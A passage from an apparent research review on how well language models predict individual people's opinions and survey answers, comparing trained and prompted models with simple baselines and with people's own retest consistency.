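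The training objective is a more likely cause. The loss counts every word of the response, and the position is only a tiny part, so the model can improve mainly by learning how people write. The trained model also answered "other" more often and sometimes reached the length limit before naming a position. Both count as errors, so part of the fall in accuracy came from the form of the output. By contrast, researchers who trained models on survey answers trained them to predict the answer itself.

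Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *HumanLM*, found a similar weakness on six collections of real writing, including comments on news videos and political blogs. Models trained to imitate this writing picked up users' tone but often expressed the opposite opinion.

HumanLM is trained with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earn rewards. The model generates descriptions of the user's probable state, such as their stance, emotions and values. Another LLM scores how well each description fits the user's real response, and these scores serve as rewards alongside scores for the generated response. HumanLM's responses averaged 13.2 out of 100 for agreement with the real ones, compared with 10.4 for the best alternative, so they still missed most of what people said. Wu and colleagues had 111 people write their own reply to a Reddit post and compare it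 with replies from three models. HumanLM's reply was the most similar in 41.4% of cases, compared with 30.6% and 27.9% for the other two models.

Another approach is to accept that the same person could have replied in several ways. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, reward a model when an LLM judge, given the user's history, finds the model's reply hard to distinguish from the user's own. In chats with AI systems and in Reddit discussions, this worked better than training the model to match the one real reply. However, the judge might accept a reply that gets the user's opinion wrong, if it sounds like the user and takes a side they could plausibly have taken.

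### Rewarding the correct position

Zhao and colleagues also tried rewarding Qwen3-8B for the position alone. They used a reinforcement-learning method called GRPO, in which the model produces a group of responses to the same task and training favours those that score above the group's average. Each group had eight responses. A correct position earned 1, an incorrect one 0 and an unusable response −1. In its simplest form, the signal for response *i* is

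$$A_i=r_i-\bar r$$

where *r* is the response's reward and the barred *r* is the average for the group. If two of the eight responses are correct and the rest are incorrect, the average is 0.25. The correct responses get a signal of 0.75 and the others get −0.25. If all eight are correct or all eight are incorrect, every signal is 0 and the rewards teach the model nothing about that task.

Accuracy on 283 validation tasks rose from 21.4% to 25.0% in the first 150 training steps, then to 25.4% in the next 150. The share of eight-response groups with any difference in rewards fell from 44.0% in the first 50 steps to 40.3% in the last 50. If each response had an independent 25% chance of being correct, about 90% of groups would contain a difference. The model therefore mostly repeats the same answer to a given task, as it did in the tests with several attempts. Groups with identical rewards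 provide no useful comparisons for training, which probably contributed to the plateau, though Zhao and colleagues show only that the two occurred together.

One possible remedy is to train more often on tasks that the model sometimes gets right. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026; a different team despite the matching surnames) did this in *Learning to Simulate Individuals from Macro Social Signals* while training a model to forecast prediction-market prices. They also favoured examples where the forecast improved when the model was given a hint about which groups had moved the price. They then tested the model, without further training, on imitating people who had commented on political blogs. It scored 3.4 out of 100 for matching the real responses, compared with 2.4 for the original model and 0.9 for a version trained without selecting examples this way. The selection seems to matter, but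 these scores are very low, and the test doesn't separate the effect of difficulty from that of the hints. It also doesn't show whether the remedy would work when the model is rewarded for predicting an individual's position.

### Reading earlier comments separately

For their own method, Zhao and colleagues leave the language model unchanged and score every position on the list, so the correct one can't be missing from the candidates. The direct score is the log-probability that the model gives to position *j* after reading the discussion *X* and the user's labelled history *H*:

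$$B_j=\log \pi(j\mid X,H)$$

The evidence score comes from up to eight of the user's earlier comments, chosen for their similarity to the new discussion. These can include comments that have no stance labels. The model reads each comment *i* separately and estimates the probability *p* that its writer would take each position. It also estimates a weight *w* between 0 and 1 for how likely the comment is to say anything about the question. The evidence score is a weighted average:

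$$S_j=\sum_i \frac{w_i}{\sum_h w_h}\log p_i(j)$$

The method then combines the two scores into a probability for each position:

$$P(j)=\frac{e^{aB_j+bS_j}}{\sum_k e^{aB_k+bS_k}}$$

The only trained values are *a* and *b*, which set how much each score counts. Suppose there are two positions, and *a* and *b* are both 1. The direct scores give probabilities of 30% for the first position and 70% for the second. One earlier comment, with a weight of 0.9, suggests 80% and 20%. Another, with a weight of 0.1, suggests 40% and 60%. The combined probability of the first position is about 59%, so the more relevant comment has changed the prediction from the second position to the first.

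One weakness is that the formula uses only the comments' relative weights. If the weights were 0.009 and 0.001 instead, the result would be the same, even though these weights indicate that both comments are almost certainly irrelevant. The formula can therefore count as much "evidence" for a person with no useful record on a subject as for someone who has discussed it often.

With Qwen3-8B, the method reached 28.04% accuracy and a macro F1 of 21.83, compared with 26.89% and 20.53 for direct generation. Zhao and colleagues then changed or removed parts of the method.

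| Version | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 28.04% | 21.83 |
| Direct scores only | 25.48% | 19.00 |
| Evidence scores only | 23.94% | 20.06 |
| Evidence from another user's comments | 25.65% | 19.93 |
| Evidence from the user's most recent comments | 27.91% | 22.30 |
| The same comments added to the direct prompt | 27.53% | 19.94 |

Using another user's comments reduced accuracy by 2.4 points to 25.65%, almost the same as using no extra comments. This would be expected if the method were using evidence about the particular person. But the swap affected only the evidence score, while the direct score still used the correct user's labelled history, so the drop measures the value of the extra comments and not of the whole history. The method also searched the other user's history for relevant comments, which should reduce the change of topic that Romanova and colleagues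 warn about, but it cannot find a close match if that user has never discussed the subject.

The statistical evidence is weak. The full method's macro F1 was 2.83 points higher than with direct scores alone, with a 95% interval from 0.14 to 5.28, and 1.89 points higher than with another user's comments, with an interval from −0.17 to 3.90. Neither difference was significant after the Holm correction, which sets a stricter standard when a study makes several comparisons because more comparisons make it more likely that an apparent effect will arise by chance.

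It is also unclear how much the separate reading adds. Putting the same comments in the prompt instead lowered accuracy by only half a point, so most of the gain in accuracy may come from showing the model more of what the user had written. Separate reading had a larger advantage in macro F1, but the interval for that difference included zero. Choosing the user's latest comments worked about as well as searching for relevant ones.

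## Comparison with simple predictors and with people's own consistency

Whether 60% accuracy is good depends on what a simpler method would score on the same answers, and several of the studies so far don't report that score. Other researchers have compared language models with simple predictors, which a model should beat to be worth using. Some have also asked people the same questions twice, because how often people repeat their answers roughly indicates the highest accuracy possible.

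### What each comparison shows

The simple predictors differ mainly in the information they use. A demographic lookup finds people with the same demographics and gives their most common answer. A regression uses other people's answers to set how much weight each detail about a person gets. Collaborative filtering predicts a person's answer from people with similar records.

| Predictor | Information it uses | What a higher score for the model suggests | Needs other people's answers to the question? |
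|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | None | The model's answers are better than guesses | No |
| Most common answer | Everyone's answers to the question | The model can tell people apart | Yes |
| Demographic lookup | Answers from people with the same demographics | The model adds something to the group's usual answer | Yes |
| Regression | Demographics or earlier answers, and other people's answers | The model gets more out of the details it has | Yes |
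| Copying | The person's answer to the most similar question | The model does more than match wording | No |
| Collaborative filtering | Everyone's answers to many questions | Wording or general knowledge adds something to the patterns in the answers | Yes |

Simple predictors can be harder to beat than more elaborate ones. Copying a person's earlier answer can work very well when a survey includes two nearly identical questions, and a regression fitted to too little data can do worse than always predicting the most common answer.

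The "most common answer" can also mean either the most common answer across all statements or the most common answer to each one. Suppose 80% of people agree with each of five statements and 80% disagree with each of another five. Always predicting "agree" is right half the time, while predicting the more common answer to each statement is right 80% of the time. A model that used only each statement's popularity would beat the first baseline by 30 percentage points, without any information about individuals. The majority baseline for Debate.org was of the first kind and predicted PRO for every debate. This mattered less there than it would in most surveys, because the models in the blind condition did little better than chance.

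### Predictors that use other people's answers

Chen and colleagues compared four language models with simple predictors on two surveys. Ten questions, on subjects such as abortion, gun permits and trust in other people, came from General Social Survey interviews from 2016 to 2024. Another 16 came from the World Values Survey, which covered 63 countries and often used a scale from 1 to 10.

The models received the question and a person's demographics, which for the American survey included party and political views. The simple predictors used the same kinds of demographics, but Chen and colleagues fitted them to the answers of half the respondents, then tested them on people from the other half. The lookup for the American survey matched people on education, race, sex and political views. If it found fewer than 20 matches, it used only education and race, and if that also failed, it gave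 the most common answer overall.

The table shows the percentage of answers each method predicted exactly. Chen and colleagues asked the models for either a single answer or a probability for every option. When they asked for probabilities, the most probable option counted as the prediction.

| Predictor | General Social Survey, single answer | General Social Survey, probabilities | World Values Survey, single answer | World Values Survey, probabilities |
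|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.7 | 58.3 | 17.0 | 26.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.3 | 58.9 | 23.6 | 27.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 56.9 | 58.2 | 24.9 | 26.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.6 | 50.9 | 17.9 | 18.2 |
| Demographic lookup | 58.9 | 58.9 | 38.8 | 38.8 |

These scores leave out unusable outputs, which made up 85% of Llama-3.1-8B's probability forecasts for the World Values Survey and 40% of Haiku's.

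No language model beat the lookup. On the American questions, a logistic regression did, at 62.2%, while a random forest scored 58.3%. The better language models are best regarded as tied with the lookup on these questions, because small changes to the prompt affected their accuracy. When Chen and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options, Haiku's accuracy rose from 58.7% to 60.6%, above the lookup but below the regression.

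On the World Values Survey, every model was at least 11 points behind the lookup in exact accuracy. This measure probably exaggerates the gap, because when the true answer is 8, it counts a prediction of 7 as just as wrong as a prediction of 1. Llama-3.3-70B missed by 1.83 scale points on average and the lookup by 1.74. But the lookup always gave the most common answer, which maximizes exact matches and doesn't minimize the average error. A lookup that gave each group's median answer would probably have had a larger lead in average error.

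The models did badly partly because they relied too heavily on demographics. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks but up to 67% of the variation in the models' answers.

The simple predictors had learned from other people's answers to the same questions, on average about 4,300 for each American question and about 45,000 for each question in the World Values Survey. The language models had none of these answers. Someone with that much data has little reason to ask a language model to predict from demographics, but the simple predictors can't be built without it. Neither the predictors nor the models saw a person's earlier stances, so the study doesn't test how well models use them.

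### Scoring the probabilities

A single answer may omit some of the information a model has about a person's likely response. *Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) tested 14 "decision models", a new kind of language model that returns a probability for each point on a rating scale instead of writing text. The models predicted how 100 of the 263 Lithuanian employees in a survey had answered 68 questions about work. They received 11 details about each person, including age, education, position and how much recent change at work had affected them, but none of the person's answers to the 68 questions.

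Their main measure was the ranked probability score, which takes account of how far a forecast is from the true answer. For a scale with *K* points,

$$\text{RPS}=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}(F_k-O_k)^2$$

where *F* is the forecast probability that the answer is *k* or lower, and *O* is 1 if the person's answer was *k* or lower and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. Suppose a person answers 4 on a scale of 1 to 5. A forecast that is certain of 3 scores 0.25, and one that is certain of 1 scores 0.75. Giving all five answers the same probability scores 0.15, so a confident near miss does worse than a forecast with no information at all.

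The benchmark used the answer frequencies of the other 163 employees as the forecast for every test respondent. If 30% of those employees chose 4 on a question, the forecast probability of 4 was 30%. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also fitted a regression to the same 163 people, using the same profile that the models received.

| Forecast | Compared with other people's answer frequencies |
|---|---|
| Regression on the profile | 1.0% better |
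| 14 decision models | 6% to 55% worse (median 20%) |
| Equal probability for every answer | 42% worse |
| The decision models' forecasts, rounded to one answer | 48% to 105% worse |
| 31 text-generating models, up to 20 answers per person | 41% to 104% worse (median 57%) |

The last row covers only 26 to 30 of the employees, for whom each text-generating model had answered the whole survey repeatedly.

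Most of the decision models' error came from misjudging how common each answer was. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė replaced each person's forecast with the model's average forecast, the result was still 7% to 51% worse than the benchmark. The models ranked people from low to high on a question about as well as the regression did, with average rank correlations of 0.10 to 0.19 compared with 0.15. So they got roughly as much information from the profile as the regression did, but their forecasts varied too much from person to person.

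Blending each forecast with the other employees' answer frequencies removed most of the error. The best blends gave the model a weight of only 5% to 25%. Their results ranged from 0.5% worse than the benchmark to 0.9% better, but none was reliably better.

The text-generating models did worse mainly because they gave nearly the same answer each time, which amounts to an overconfident forecast. For all 31 models, the model's pooled answers for everyone on the panel predicted each person better than its answers for that person did. This doesn't necessarily mean that the profile made the predictions worse, because pooled answers are also more spread out and the ranked probability score penalises a forecast that is too narrow.

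The regression's tiny gain suggests that the profile is little help in predicting how a person will answer these questions. The regression was fitted to only 163 people, though, and a larger sample might have revealed more. Someone's answers to the other 67 questions would surely be more informative, but the models did not receive them. The findings give reason to doubt forecasts built from a profile, but they cover only one country and one subject, and they do not show whether a model given a person's earlier answers could beat the benchmark.

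### Copying the most similar answer

Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl gave Gemini 3.7 Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna and Mistral 4 Small about 20%, 50% or 80% of each person's answers to a survey and had them predict the rest. One of their two surveys asked 500 people 22 questions about automated vehicles, and the other asked 426 people 21 questions about light electric vehicles. In the first survey, those shares were 4, 11 or 18 answers per person.

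The simple predictor turned each possible answer to a hidden question into a sentence and compared its embedding with the embeddings of sentences the person had already endorsed. It chose the answer whose embedding was closest to that of any single endorsed sentence. One version used Sentence-BERT embeddings and the other used newer embeddings from Google's Gemini. Neither version learned from other respondents, so the simple predictors and the language models had the same information about each person.

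Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl used weighted kappa to measure agreement with the real answers. It is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, and an error of two scale points counts four times as much as an error of one.

| Answers revealed | Automated vehicles: models that beat both predictors | Light electric vehicles: models that beat both predictors |
|---|---|---|
| About 20% | All three | None |
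| About 50% | All three | Gemini 3.7 Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna |
| About 80% | All three | Gemini 3.7 Flash |

The table counts only statistically significant differences. Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl's significance tests support a narrower claim than their statement that all the models outperformed both predictors in every test except the 20% test on light electric vehicles.

In that 20% test, copying also preserved the relationships between questions slightly better than the language models did. On a measure where 1 means the predicted pattern of relationships perfectly matches the real one, copying with Gemini embeddings scored 0.95 and the three language models scored 0.87 to 0.91. For automated vehicles, copying did much worse, scoring 0.74 compared with 0.91 to 0.94 for the language models.

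Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl suggest that the language models may have seen the data on automated vehicles in training, which could explain the difference between the surveys. Those data are public, unlike the other survey's, and the subject is more widely studied. If the models had memorised some of the answers, their lead on that survey would overstate how well they can predict opinions in a new one. With only two surveys, this explanation remains a guess.

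Copying might also have done better with an encoder trained to separate opposing views, which untuned embeddings often place close together. The study didn't include a predictor that gives the most common answer to each question, so its results don't show whether the models would have beaten one.

### Predicting from people with similar records

Shopping and film sites use collaborative filtering to recommend things. In the usual form that *Multidimensional Item Response Theory in the Style of Collaborative Filtering* (2023) describes, a program approximates a large, incomplete table of answers *U* by multiplying two smaller ones:

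$$U\approx\Theta X^{T}$$

The first, Θ, has a short list of numbers for each person, and *X* has a short list for each question. Kim and Lee used this matrix factorisation for comparison. In the example below, one number per person and one per question is enough, with 1 for "agree" and −1 for "disagree".

| Person | Stricter gun laws | More climate spending | Lower taxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | −1 |
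| Ben | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Carla | 1 | 1 | ? |

If Ana's number is 1, Ben's is −1, and the questions' numbers are 1, 1 and −1, then each answer Ana and Ben gave equals the person's number times the question's number. Carla's two answers show that her number is 1, so her predicted answer on taxes is 1 × −1 = −1, or "disagree". The program needs only the pattern of answers and does not read the questions.

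*Simple Surveys* (2019), an early attempt to apply this technique to social surveys, proposed shortening long questionnaires by asking each person a few questions and predicting the remaining answers.

In the tests described earlier, methods that learn from other people's answers to the same question did at least as well as language models. Matrix factorisation filled in missing answers as accurately as the system that Kim and Lee built on a language model, and Ma and Powell's random forest was more accurate than GPT-4o.

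Suh, Moon and Chang (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Human Simulation*, reached a similar conclusion with a graph neural network, a program that learns from connections between items. They treated people and possible answers as points, linked each person to the answers they chose, and trained the network to predict missing links. It matched or beat strong language-model methods at predicting choices between fixed options, despite being about a thousand times smaller.

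*Aplaud* argues that collaborative filtering does not suit surveys, partly because everyone answers the same questions. That seems to be an advantage, since a full table of answers makes it easier to learn which opinions go together. Its other objection, that these methods ignore what the questions mean, is much stronger.

### Questions nobody has answered

Suppose someone adds a fourth question to the table above, on legalising marijuana, and nobody has answered it yet. The program predicts Carla's answer by multiplying her number by the question's number, but the question's number could be 1 or −1, since both fit the existing answers equally well. If Ana then says yes and Ben says no, the question's number is probably 1, and the program can predict that Carla will say yes.

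A language model can estimate the missing number from the question's wording because it was trained on what people write about marijuana and related subjects. Kim and Lee's trained system does something very similar, and was 64.8% accurate on unasked questions. Like collaborative filtering, the most common answer, the demographic lookup and ordinary regression can't be used for a new question, because they all require existing answers to it. A language model with modest accuracy could therefore be the best choice for a new question, though it would be a poor choice for one that people have already answered.

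A model has to beat copying, random choice and a fixed guess such as always predicting "agree". On new Debate.org propositions, the trained encoder beat the fixed guess by about six points. The tests by Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl give the most direct comparison with copying, because neither the models nor the copying method learned from other people's answers to the hidden questions, unless the models had memorised some. The tests suggest that a model usually beats copying on a new question, but may not when given only a few of the person's answers.

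None of these studies compares a language model with collaborative filtering on completely new questions, because collaborative filtering can't make predictions about a question until some people have answered it. The two could be compared once a few people had. Blair and colleagues needed about 50 labelled comparisons from a topic before votes on it became more useful than general training, which suggests that a language model's advantage might not last long as answers come in. However, they were predicting which statements people preferred, and survey questions might need more or fewer answers.

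### How often people repeat their own answers

A low score may also reflect inconsistency in people's own answers. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024, revised November 2026) measured this inconsistency in 1,052 US adults in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. Each participant had a two-hour interview with an AI voice interviewer, completed surveys and took part in behavioural experiments. The researchers then simulated each person using different parts of this information and tested the simulations on withheld answers.

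On General Social Survey questions, participants gave the same answer two weeks later 79.5% of the time. A simulation with both the interview and the survey answers was right 72.8% of the time. That is its raw accuracy. Dividing it by the participants' own consistency gives a normalised accuracy of

$$\frac{72.8}{79.5}=0.916$$

or about 92%. This does not mean that the simulation predicted 92% of the answers correctly.

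| Information about the person | Raw accuracy | Normalised accuracy | Share of the gap between demographics and retest closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 0% |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 87% | 47% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 47% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 65% |
| Training on other participants' records and answers to the same questions | 75.2% | 95% | 77% |

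The last two columns are calculated from the raw figures. Normalised accuracy makes every method look good, because even demographics alone reach 76%. The last column better shows what earlier answers contribute. Survey answers closed almost half of the gap between demographics and the participants' own consistency, much more than most of the prompting experiments described earlier would suggest.

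In an earlier version, *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, the survey record included other questions from the General Social Survey and a personality test. Many of the known answers may therefore have concerned the same subjects as the withheld ones, so the result doesn't show how well a simulation would do on an unfamiliar subject. Normalised accuracy in that version was 83% with the interview and 86% with both the interview and the survey record. In another version, *LLM Agents Grounded in Self-Reports Enable General-Purpose Simulation of Individuals*, it was 85% with the interview, a figure people still sometimes quote. The raw percentages are safer to compare than these ratios.

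Park and colleagues got the highest accuracy from an open-weight model they trained on other participants' data, including their answers to the target questions. It beat the best simulation without this training by 2.4 points. Knowing how other people answered therefore still seems to help even with a very detailed record of the individual, though the two simulations also used different models.

The simulated population was still unrealistic in some ways, even though predictions of individuals improved. Park and colleagues measured eight distortions, including excessive correlations between answers and exaggerated ideological sorting. Using both the interview and the survey answers removed a median of 53.5% of the distortion found with demographics alone, and the trained model removed 69.3%. Richer information about people did not improve predictions of their choices in economic games played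 for real money.

### Why noise limits every predictor

Suppose someone answers "yes" to a question 90% of the time and "no" 10% of the time, depending on mood or attention. The best prediction is "yes", which is right 90% of the time. More evidence about the person's views can't improve it, because the remaining variation has nothing to do with those views.

Someone who answers "yes" to a question 90% of the time and "no" otherwise would give the same answer on a retest 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82). An ideal predictor would always answer "yes" and match them 90% of the time, because only the person's answer varies. Retest consistency is therefore not a strict upper limit on a predictor's accuracy.

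For questions with two options, if people answer each time according to fixed tendencies, the highest possible accuracy *A* lies within a range set by the retest rate *R*:

$$R\le A\le\frac{1+\sqrt{2R-1}}{2}$$

At a retest rate of 79.5%, the best possible score ranges from 79.5%, if people answer some questions at random and the rest with complete consistency, to 88.4%, if everyone is slightly inconsistent on every question. Many General Social Survey questions have more than two options, so these figures are only a rough guide to the study by Park and colleagues. If they did apply, the simulation's 72.8% would be between 82% and 92% of the best possible score.

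The time between the two surveys also affects how consistent people appear. People who remember their first answers will look more consistent than they are, and those who change their minds will look less consistent. Two weeks is long enough for people to forget some of their answers but probably too short for many to change their opinions.

The limit also depends on the form of the answers. In the data Bang and colleagues used, people switched sides on an issue in 8.1% of cases over ten days, a retest rate of 91.9%. Someone who moves from "agree" to "strongly agree" counts as consistent on that measure but as inconsistent if the answers must match exactly. The retest rate from one survey is therefore a poor guide to the limit for another. The Debate.org studies give no retest rate, so it is unclear how far their models' 58% or 59% accuracy is from the limit.

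### Human guessers

It would also be useful to compare a model with people who read the same record, but the available evidence concerns a different task, predicting the average effects of experiments. *Large Language Models as Simulative Agents for Neurodivergent Adult Psychometric Profiles* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-4's predictions were more accurate on average than those of 2,659 human forecasters, although it tended to overestimate the size of effects. This task requires knowing how people in general respond, and a forecaster could be good at it without being able to tell one person's opinions from another's.

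None of the studies discussed here asked people to predict an individual's stance on a new issue from the same earlier stances that a model received. Such a test would help explain the modest scores on Debate.org. If human readers were also right about 60% of the time, the voting records would probably contain little usable evidence about the new votes. If they were right 75% of the time, the models would be missing evidence that people can use.
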